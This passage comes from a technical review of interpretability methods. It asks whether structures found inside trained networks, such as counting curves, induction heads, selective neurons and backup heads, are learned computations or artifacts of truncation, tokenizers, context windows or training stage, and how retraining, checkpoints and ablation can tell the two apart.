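Attention heads in the first layer approximate the two parts on the right. They estimate the number of tokens from how their attention is divided between the last line break and the tokens after it. They then multiply this number by the average token length, about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head covers a different range. Five heads in the first layer together predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reached 0.97.

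The count lies along a curve that twists through six dimensions of the residual stream. Those dimensions contain 95% of the variation between the average vectors for the 150 possible counts. Ten features from a sparse dictionary are each active on a section of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters. Other heads then compare the count with the line width, and later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to predict.

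Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve. When they removed those dimensions in an early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In one example, the line had 42 characters so far and the next word would not fit. They could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the count with the average vector for other counts.

This is a learned computation, and it takes this form partly because of the tokenizer. A model that read single characters would still have to count them, but every token would have a length of one, so the model would have no lengths to look up and nothing to correct. For comparison, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found a single cell in a character-level LSTM that started each line at a high value and decayed a little with every character. The comparison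 is loose because an LSTM also has a memory that can keep a running total, and a transformer does not.

A retraining experiment could separate the two influences. With a tokenizer whose tokens average three characters, the 4 in the formula should become a 3. The curve should still cover the same range of character counts, because line widths are a property of the text. Gurnee and colleagues could not test this because they analyzed one finished model. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* also reports a counting curve, in a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks.

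The ripples in the curve are weaker evidence of counting than they look. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its neighbours and repelled by the rest, and the same ripples formed. They also note that GPT-2's position vectors form a similar spiral. Ripples seem to appear whenever a network fits many ordered values into a few dimensions.

### What a truncated gradient leaves out

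A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a state $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t, \theta)$, where $x_t$ is the input and $\theta$ the weights. The weights are the same at every step, so the gradient of the loss $\ell_t$ has one term for each step up to $t$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t}\, J_t J_{t-1}\cdots J_{s+1}\, \frac{\partial F_s}{\partial \theta}, \qquad J_j = \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}$$

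The term for step $s$ measures how the loss at $t$ would change if the weights had been slightly different at step $s$ alone. Computing all the terms means storing the whole history, so engineers usually keep only the last $k$ terms. The loss at $t$ then does not directly train the network to store information $k$ or more steps before it is used at $t$.

In practice, engineers cut the sequence into chunks of $k$ steps and stop the gradient at each boundary. A loss near the start of a chunk can reach back only a few steps. For two steps a distance $d$ apart, the share of positions at which both fall into the same chunk is

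$$1 - \frac{d}{k} \quad \text{for } d < k$$

and zero for longer distances. With chunks of 100 steps, a dependency of 50 steps gets a direct gradient half of the time and one of 90 steps only a tenth of the time. The mark that truncation leaves on a network may therefore be a gradual fading and not a sharp edge at 100.

How much truncation matters depends on how fast the signal would fade without it. If each factor $J_j$ shrinks the signal by 10%, less than 0.003% is left after 100 steps, so truncation loses almost nothing. If each factor shrinks it by only 1%, 37% is left. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) uses such decay to bound the error. *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property* (2026) proves that under exponential decay the error also shrinks exponentially with distance from the cuts.

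When the signal does not fade fast enough, truncation can point the gradient the wrong way. *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) gives an example with a row of 23 units. At each step, every unit keeps half of its value and adds half of its right-hand neighbour's. The network also adds a number $\theta$ to the first 10 units and subtracts it from the other 13. Training has to find the $\theta$ that makes the leftmost unit equal 1. In the long run, each of the first 10 units contributes $2\theta$ to the leftmost one and each of the others contributes $-2\theta$. The total is $-6\theta$, so the right answer is $\theta = -1/6$.

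The contribution of unit $i$ takes $2i-1$ steps to arrive on average. In a chunk of $k$ steps, the truncated gradient therefore counts only about a fraction $1-(2i-1)/k$ of it, as long as $k$ is large enough for all the contributions to arrive. If we add up the 23 units, the average estimated effect of $\theta$ on the leftmost unit is

$$-6 + \frac{658}{k}$$

The correct value is −6. With $k=10$ the gradient includes only positive contributions. With $k=100$ the formula gives about +0.6, which has the wrong sign, and with $k=200$ it gives about −2.7. This matches the experiment, in which training diverged with chunks of 10 and 100 steps and converged with chunks of 200. The chunks had to be much longer than the 23 steps a signal takes to cross the row.

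Tallec and Ollivier chose the example to make truncation fail. On ordinary text, truncation had only a small effect. An LSTM trained on characters with chunks of 50 steps reached a test loss of 1.43 bits per character. Their unbiased method, which cuts at random places and rescales the gradient to compensate, reached 1.40.

### What networks learn beyond the cut

Truncation stops the gradient, but the state usually still passes from one chunk to the next. The network can therefore have information from before the cut even though it was never directly trained to keep it. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) notes that, for this reason, even a one-step backward pass can indirectly teach longer dependencies.

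In the classic demonstration, Karpathy and colleagues cut the gradient at 100 characters and still found a cell that stayed on inside quotation marks for about 230 characters. The cutoff therefore didn't limit the network to structure of 100 characters or less. They suggested that the cell had learned from shorter quotations and generalized to longer ones.

*Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) helps to explain when this works. In sequences of 1,024 steps, Jiang separated the part of the gradient that crosses boundaries placed every 128 steps from the rest. The part that crossed boundaries made up only about 2% of the gradient in a task where the network applied a fixed rule at every step and got immediate feedback, but 26% in a task where it had to store pairs of items and look them up later. When Jiang removed that part during training, accuracy on the lookup task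 fell from 96.3% to 0.6%.

A network can learn a rule from nearby examples if the same rule applies everywhere, as with quotation marks, but it cannot learn to store a particular fact if the only feedback comes from beyond the truncation length. So a structure that fades near that length is more likely to be a training artifact if it stores particular items than if it tracks a general rule.

Jiang also changed only the backward pass, rescaling the gradient wherever it had shrunk too much. At 128 times the training length, accuracy on the lookup task rose from 25.6% to 41.7%. The data, loss and forward computation were the same, so the gain came from the change to the gradient. Jiang chose the settings using the same tests, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

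### Failure past the training length

Newer recurrent designs, such as state-space models (Mamba is the best-known family), can in principle process text of any length because their state has a fixed size. But they often become much worse just past the length they were trained on. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, trained several such models with different window lengths and found that those trained with longer windows kept working on longer text. The length at which a model fails therefore depends on its training window, as we would expect of a training artifact.

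They attribute the failure to starting every training sequence from a state of zeros, so the model trains only on states that arise within one window. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048-token sequences, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048, and the model had not trained on such states. One Mamba-2 model showed the failure only after training on more than 7.5 times the text usually recommended for its size, which fits the idea that a model gradually specializes in the states that occur in training.

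To see which part of the text affects a prediction, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared the model's probabilities $q$ for the next token with and without the first $t$ tokens of the text $x$:

$$\frac12 \sum_{v} \left| q(v \mid x_{0:T}) - q(v \mid x_{t:T}) \right|$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $T$ is the current position. A value of 0 means the early tokens have no effect. Models that failed on long text had high values even for tokens thousands of positions back. In models that used gated linear attention and had trained on 512 tokens, the influence changed sharply at a distance of 512.

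Very little training repaired the problem. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training official Mamba-2 models for 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with four kinds of starting state:

| Starting state | Result on sequences of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement in the smallest model, none in the two larger ones |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement in the two smaller models, but not in the largest |
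| Final state from an unrelated text | Worked in all three models |
| Final state from the preceding chunk of the same text | Worked in all three models |

The last method is ordinary truncated training with the state carried over. It did no better than starting from the state left by an unrelated text, so the models needed practice with realistic states rather than long dependencies. The repaired models had larger states at almost every position, so state size was not the problem. With 500 steps, models trained on 2,000-token sequences could handle 128,000 tokens.

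This gives interpreters a test that takes less compute than retraining from scratch. If a boundary disappears after 100 steps of further training, the network probably already had most of what it needs to handle longer text. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) describes other repairs, which adjust how fast Mamba's state decays and don't change the training data.

Not every model has such a boundary. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) trained a GPT-2-style transformer and a state-space model to predict simple physical systems from 30-step sequences, then tested them on 50-step sequences. The transformer's error rose after step 30, while the state-space model's error stayed fairly stable.

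### Windows and packed documents in transformers

A transformer has no state to carry over from one window to the next, so it can't use anything outside the current window. If engineers cut a long text into windows of $W$ tokens, two tokens $d$ apart fall into the same window with probability $1-d/W$, the same as with truncated gradients. With a window of 1,024 tokens, the model can learn from only half of the pairs that are 512 tokens apart.

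The way a model encodes position also creates artifacts. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and none for position 1,025. Most newer models instead rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position, so text beyond the window produces combinations of angles that did not occur in training. *Mamba Modulation* mentions that rescaling these angles, sometimes with a little extra training, can extend the window up to tenfold. A feature that is active only near position 1,000 may therefore reflect the window more than the text, especially since a window usually starts at an arbitrary place in a document.

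Documents rarely fit the window exactly, so engineers pack them end to end and cut wherever the window is full. With documents of 1,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, each window contains about four documents, and about a quarter of documents are cut in two. Unless the engineers block attention between documents, the model has to learn to ignore the earlier documents in the window. Attention heads that detect document boundaries could exist for this reason alone, and a model trained with attention blocked at the boundaries would not need them.

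Few experiments have measured how context windows and packing affect a particular structure inside a transformer. Fu and colleagues did this for their number vectors by training the same model on text cut into windows of different lengths, and on text packed so that each sequence contained only a few numbers. The table gives the probe's score for the last digit.

| Training text | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
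|---|---|
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 1 number per sequence | 45.0% |
| At most 2 numbers per sequence | 53.0% |
| At most 8 numbers per sequence | 77.2% |
| Original text | 85.4% |

The periods stayed at 2, 5 and 10 under all of these conditions, so neither the window nor the packing explains them. But both affected how well the vectors separated the digits. On the original text, switching from Muon to AdamW lowered the score to 72.1%, about as much as cutting the windows to 64 tokens.

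### Moving the cut

The test for either kind of cut is to move it and measure whether the structure's scale or boundary moves too. Microscopists did the same when they recognized knife damage in frozen sections by its direction.

Suppose a model's tokens average four characters and its window is 1,024 tokens. An interpreter finds that earlier text stops affecting the predictions at a distance of 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 characters. The limit might come from the text, whose dependencies may rarely be longer. It might come from the window. Or the architecture might favour a certain number of tokens, whatever they contain. Two retrained models can tell these explanations apart:

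| Model | Limit if the text sets it | Limit if the number of tokens sets it | Limit if the window sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Same tokenizer, window of 2,048 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Tokens of two characters, window of 2,048 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |

Neither retrained model is enough by itself, because doubling the window leaves the text confounded with the number of tokens, and halving the tokens leaves it confounded with the window.

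Real measurements will fall between these values. If the limit moves from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ when the window grows from $W_1$ to $W_2$, a useful summary is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(\ell_2/\ell_1)}{\ln(W_2/W_1)}$$

A limit that moves from 1,000 to 1,900 tokens when the window doubles gives a $\beta$ of 0.93, so it follows the window closely. One that moves to 1,050 gives 0.07. A limit that moves to 1,400 gives 0.49, which could mean that the text has dependencies of up to 1,400 tokens and the original window cut them short. Doubling the window again would show whether this is right. If it is, the limit should stay at 1,400.

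Doubling the context window also doubles the amount of text in each training batch if the number of sequences stays the same, so the experimenter should halve that number.

### What else a new tokenizer changes

A new tokenizer changes more things at once than a new context window does. In the experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer. Both models had a window of 4,096 tokens, which held about 4,100 bytes for the byte-level model and about 19,300 for the Gemma-2 tokenizer model. The byte-level model also did nearly five times as much computation per byte.

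Giving every model the same text would remove the first difference but require different numbers of training steps. Altıntaş and colleagues tried this with four of the models. The amount of text affected accuracy on the ordinary questions but did not explain the differences in robustness. Both versions are worth running, because a structure that differs between two tokenizers under both kinds of matching is unlikely to depend on the amount of text or the number of steps alone.

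The loss itself also changes its meaning. Suppose one model cuts a text of 4,000 bytes into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 3.0 bits, and another cuts it into 2,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.6 bits. The second has the lower loss per token but needs 3,200 bits for the whole text, while the first needs 3,000. Researchers therefore usually compare bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{token}}$$

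In the example this gives 0.75 for the first model and 0.80 for the second, so the first is better.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. An untrained model that gives all $V$ tokens the same probability needs $\log_2 V$ bits per token. A larger vocabulary raises this number but lowers the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, untrained models had the lowest bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000. With a vocabulary of 200,000, an untrained model scored 0.88 bits per byte lower with a tokenizer that can merge across spaces than with an ordinary one.

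They also prove that no measure can meet all three of these conditions: give its best score only to the true probabilities, give equal scores to models that make the same predictions, and give equal scores to all untrained models. Bits per byte meets the first two. It is a reasonable choice for comparing trained networks, because two models that assign the same probabilities to the same text get the same score whatever their tokenizers.

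Models with equal bits per byte can still differ in ability. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that shared their layers and training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. On four benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and programming, the correlation between bits per byte and score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, where a strong negative value would mean that models with lower loss tend to perform better. Before attributing an internal difference to the tokenizer, an experimenter should therefore match the models on bits per byte and check that they perform equally well on the task that the structure supposedly serves.

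## Watch the structure form, and test whether it is used

Retraining a large model with a new optimizer or tokenizer is often too expensive. If its developers saved checkpoints, researchers can still see when a structure appeared, grew or faded during training. Ablating the structure at several checkpoints shows when the network used it. They can also resume training from a checkpoint while suppressing the structure, which takes less compute than a new run.

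### Neurons that respond to one class

In networks that classify images, some neurons respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to all others. These class-selective neurons looked like ideal units for interpretation because each seemed to have a meaning that a person could name. A common measure compares a neuron's average activity for its preferred class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

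$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

This selectivity index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class. A neuron that has an average activation of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

Early ablation studies disagreed about whether these neurons matter. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues removed single neurons and found no sign that the more selective ones were more important. Another group found that selectivity seemed beneficial when they removed many neurons together. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. They therefore changed the training loss to

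$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity over the network, leaving out the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different seeds at each setting.

| Network and images | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
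|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | About 3-fold | No detectable change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | No detectable change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | Fell by 0.5 points |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet-18 it fell to about 25% at the strongest setting.

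The penalty could have spread selectivity over several neurons instead of removing it, leaving a combination of neurons selective even though no single one was. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed.

Reducing selectivity improved accuracy in only one of the three networks. Biderman and colleagues summarize this work as showing that selective neurons damage performance, which is too strong. The results better support the claim that these networks learn more selectivity than they need.

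### When selectivity mattered

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues investigated why networks learn selective neurons that they don't need. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, and measured selectivity after each one. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of ResNet-50's layer groups during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off in the first three groups, but stayed high in the last.

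They next removed neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective. This did more damage early in training than later in the first and third groups, but the trend was less clear in the second. Removing neurons in random order did even more damage at every epoch. Selective neurons in these layers were therefore more important early in training than later, but never more important than the average neuron.

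To test whether the early peak mattered, Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty ($\alpha = -20$) to the first three groups, starting at different times:

| Penalty on selectivity | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start, and kept on | Much lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and kept on | About the same |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |

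Selectivity thus mattered most during the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network is nearly linear at that stage, so early layers can pass crude guesses about the class straight to the output. In support, they found that the representations in early and late layers were very similar in the first few epochs and much less similar afterwards.

The penalty may also have done harm because it was so large at the start of training. An untrained network that gives 1,000 classes equal probability has a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If the average selectivity is 0.3, the penalty adds 6, which is nearly as large as the loss. A penalty of the same strength did little harm when it began at epoch 5, but by then the network had useful features that could withstand it. A good control would penalize some unrelated property equally strongly from the start. With $\alpha = -1$, the penalty's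 starting epoch made little difference.

In two smaller networks that Ranadive and colleagues studied, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the first two groups of layers had no early peak in selectivity, yet they ended with about the same selectivity as in ResNet-50. That selectivity cannot be left over from an early peak, which complicates their description of the selective neurons in the finished network as a vestige of early training. Some selectivity may instead come from useful features that are more common in some classes, as fur is in pictures of cats.

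### Leftovers and just-so stories

The selective neurons are a favourite example of Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she criticized interpretability researchers who examine only the finished model and assume that everything they find has a function. She compared their explanations to just-so stories about how the leopard got its spots. A structure may instead be a leftover, like the human tailbone, that was useful earlier in training, or a side effect that was never useful.

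Saphra advises repeating any analysis at several checkpoints. She and her colleagues had found that text classifiers trained from different seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. The models in one cluster might just have been slower to train, and would eventually have joined the other. Some models did switch clusters between checkpoints, but those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, so the clusters were more than two stages of the same process.

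Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, extend the argument to AI research in general. They object to the habit of correcting a finished model's behaviour without asking why training produced it. They propose judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property before a training run ends, then change how it develops during the run, and finally design training to produce the property they want.

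Calling a structure a leftover can also be a just-so story, so the claim needs evidence that the structure existed earlier, that the network used it then, and that it no longer does. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) provides such evidence in a small two-layer transformer. Early in training, first-layer attention heads helped reduce the loss through their direct connection to the output. By the end, cutting that connection lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Only the direct connection was a leftover, because second-layer heads can still use what the first-layer heads write to the residual stream.

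### Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a passage and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head attends to "Dursley" and makes it a more likely next token. It usually relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, for each token, the one before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using earlier text in its context. They measured this ability as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, it rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives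 the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

Two changes can coincide because one causes the other or because both have another cause. Olsson and colleagues noted that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. To go beyond a correlation, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of the current token $j$, which other tokens use to find it, with the key of the token before:

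$$k_j' = \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(a))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $a$ is a learned number for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The result makes a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning more likely, but the new keys could also help other mechanisms that need the preceding token.

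How much induction heads seem to matter depends on the measure. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt gives examples, such as words and their opposites, and the model has to answer a new case. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy no more than ablating random heads, provided the main function-vector heads were kept. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy considerably. On the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, induction heads usually mattered more than function-vector heads.

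### Suppressing copying during training

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the causal link directly by removing much of the reward for copying. They left a token out of the loss whenever a model could predict it by finding an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens, which removed 31.7% of the tokens. They trained models with a billion parameters and, as a control, a model with the same number of tokens left out at random.

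After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy and the control with 93.5%, but the model without the copying reward reached 13.3%. By the end of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads had strongly matched repeated text at some point, compared with one head in the model without the copying reward.

The altered model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other examples. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts whose examples happened to contain the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and both began to improve at about the same point in training.

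This separates two abilities that had seemed to develop together. The sudden improvement seen by Olsson and colleagues came mostly from copying, because repetition is common in ordinary text. However, Şahin and colleagues did not eliminate induction heads, and their main comparison used one seed per condition. The models also did poorly on some tasks, averaging only 4 to 6% on translation. The experiment shows that this kind of in-context learning doesn't need the sudden formation of many induction heads, but it may still need a few.

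Şahin and colleagues also took the fifth layer's output after 5,000 training steps, which contained information about preceding tokens, and inserted it into the untrained network. Among the later heads, which were still random, the highest score for matching repeated text rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among the five strongest at the end of training. The random starting weights may therefore help determine which heads become induction heads, while repetition in the data determines whether such heads are useful.

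### Structures that fade or change jobs

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had first been induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Şahin and colleagues' results count against a strong version of this idea, since function-vector heads also developed in their altered model.

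In-context learning can disappear as training continues. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that small transformers first classified images using labelled examples in the context and later relied on what they had stored in their weights, while the loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, so it had looked permanent. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, in a similar task, the network used both the old strategy and its replacement from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, so an ablation in that period would have shown that both mattered.

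The order can also reverse. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), networks that classified characters went from relying on context to relying on their weights, while networks that fitted sine waves went the other way. So a structure that forms early is not always a simple one that the network will discard.

When a structure forms also depends on training settings. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed for a simplified transformer that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long. A structure that forms later in a run with longer contexts may therefore be the same one that forms earlier in a run with shorter contexts.

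### Changing when a structure appears

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, which learns to fill in missing words. Attention heads that specialize in grammatical relations, such as linking an adjective to its noun, appeared suddenly in training. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But among models trained from different random seeds, those with more of this attention weren't better at grammar, which was a reason to doubt the link.

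Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. Guessing would score 0.50 on the grammar test.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar score | Score on general language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
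| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Penalizing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability, which supports a causal link between the two. Rewarding syntactic attention did not improve grammar. A brief early penalty slightly lowered the loss, but the benefit faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which emerged at around 6,000 steps when they suppressed syntactic attention. When they kept the penalty on well past that point, syntactic attention never rose suddenly. Models did worst when the penalty ended in the middle of the transition.

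The penalty also makes it harder for the model to use the words most relevant to a missing word, whether or not the model has specialized heads, and this could cause some of the loss in grammatical ability. A control could penalize attention to equally useful words that have no direct grammatical relation to the missing word.

In both this experiment and that of Şahin and colleagues, a structure and an ability seemed to appear together. Intervening gave evidence for a link between them in one case and evidence against it in the other, a difference that timing alone could not have shown. An experimenter with checkpoints can run such a test by resuming training from just before the structure appears, once with the changed loss and once with the original, using the same data. Both runs need the optimizer's saved averages, because restarting Adam without them could itself disturb training.

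### Following a structure between checkpoints

Widely spaced checkpoints can make separate events look simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models. If two sudden, unrelated changes are each equally likely to happen in any of the first three gaps between checkpoints, they fall in the same gap a third of the time.

To date a sudden change in a measurement $f$, Chen and colleagues looked for the step $t$ that maximizes

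$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

This is the point where the curve bends upward most sharply over an interval $\Delta$. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so it helps to report the size of the bend and compare it across seeds. The overall loss can also hide sudden changes in particular skills. Biderman and colleagues cite work that revealed these changes by calculating the loss separately for each type of example.

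Individual features are harder to follow because an SAE trained separately at each checkpoint may learn different ones. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) instead describes features shared across checkpoints. It uses the length of a feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint to measure how far the feature has developed.

### What ablation can miss

Ablation tests whether a network uses a structure now. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating an induction head in the final model cannot show that the head's formation caused the model to develop the ability. Ablation can give the wrong answer even about present use.

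One reason is that several parts may do the same job. If either of two heads can copy a name on its own, removing one changes nothing, even though the network uses both. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from small models. This clearly impaired copying in three of them but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads at once. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on a sequence-prediction task, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

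The replacement activity can also cause damage. Suppose a neuron's value is always between 4.9 and 5.1. It carries almost no information, but setting it to zero gives later layers an input they never received in training. Replacing it with its average, 5, avoids this. An average can also be a value the neuron never takes, since a neuron that is always either −1 or 1 may have an average of 0. Yin and Steinhardt used averages for their main results, then checked those results using zeros and the outputs of other heads as replacements.

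Finally, a structure may overlap with the one that matters. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. Most of this effect disappeared when they left in place the induction heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads.

### Backup heads and dropout

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes the sentence about John and Mary with the right name. When they removed the heads that copied the name, other heads that had contributed little took over. Wang's team suggested that dropout might be responsible, since training with it favors networks that have substitutes for missing parts. If so, the backup heads would be a training artifact that also interferes with ablation.

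But dropout isn't necessary for this kind of compensation. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that this self-repair occurs in several families of models, though it is usually incomplete.

They traced some of the repair to the final normalization, which needs no backup head. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and we remove a head's output of length 6 that is perpendicular to the rest. The remaining vector has length 8, so normalization scales it up by $10/8 = 1.25$ relative to before. If the head had added 2 to the right answer's score and everything else had added 4, the score falls from 6 to $4 \times 1.25 = 5$ instead of to 4. Half of the head's contribution seems to have been replaced, although no other part has changed what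 it does.

Dropout could still increase the amount of compensation, but the effects reported in *Reading Without a Reader* don't vary consistently with its use. Removing one head had a weak effect in GPT-2, which was trained with dropout, and a clear effect in two Pythia models, which were not. But the effect was largest in OPT-125M, which was also trained with dropout. These models differ in many other ways, so measuring dropout's contribution would require pairs of models that differ only in their use of dropout.

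### When later layers depend on a leftover

Removing a leftover structure can also do damage. Suppose an early neuron always adds 3 along some direction and a later layer always subtracts 3. The two cancel, but removing only the neuron leaves an error of −3. Chen and colleagues warn that a vestigial structure can become entangled with the rest of the network in this way, so the network cannot easily recover when it is removed.

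One way to test whether the network uses the structure is to keep it switched off, continue training briefly, and compare the result with the same procedure on a random part whose removal initially raises the loss by the same amount. If the loss recovers much faster without the structure than without the random part, the network probably needed only to adjust to the structure's absence. If the loss does not recover, the network probably relied on the structure for something that is hard to replace. A fast recovery does not prove that the structure was useless, because the network may have learned another way to do the same job.

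Harm from ablating a structure also doesn't show where the structure came from. Massive activations, for example, can be essential to a finished model even if the training procedure determined their form. The table gives the most likely interpretation and the next test for each combination of a structure's history and the effect of removing it from the finished network.

| When the structure formed | Removing it hurts | Removing it does not hurt |
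|---|---|---|
| Before training, in the random weights | Training probably built on an accident of initialization. Check whether other seeds use different parts for the same job. | It is probably incidental. Compare it with null networks. |
| Early in training, and it has weakened since | The network may still use it, or later layers may only have adapted to it. Keep it switched off and train briefly. | It is probably a leftover if removing it at an earlier checkpoint did hurt. Otherwise it may always have been a side effect. |
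| Together with an ability, and it has lasted | It is probably a learned computation. Suppress or delay it during training and see whether the ability follows. | Other parts may compensate, or both changes may have had another cause. Remove similar parts together. |
| After the ability had already appeared | It may have improved or replaced an earlier mechanism. Find out what did the job at earlier checkpoints. | It may be a side effect of long training. Resume from an earlier checkpoint with a different setting, such as no weight decay. |

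## A disputed case worked through: attention sinks and massive activations

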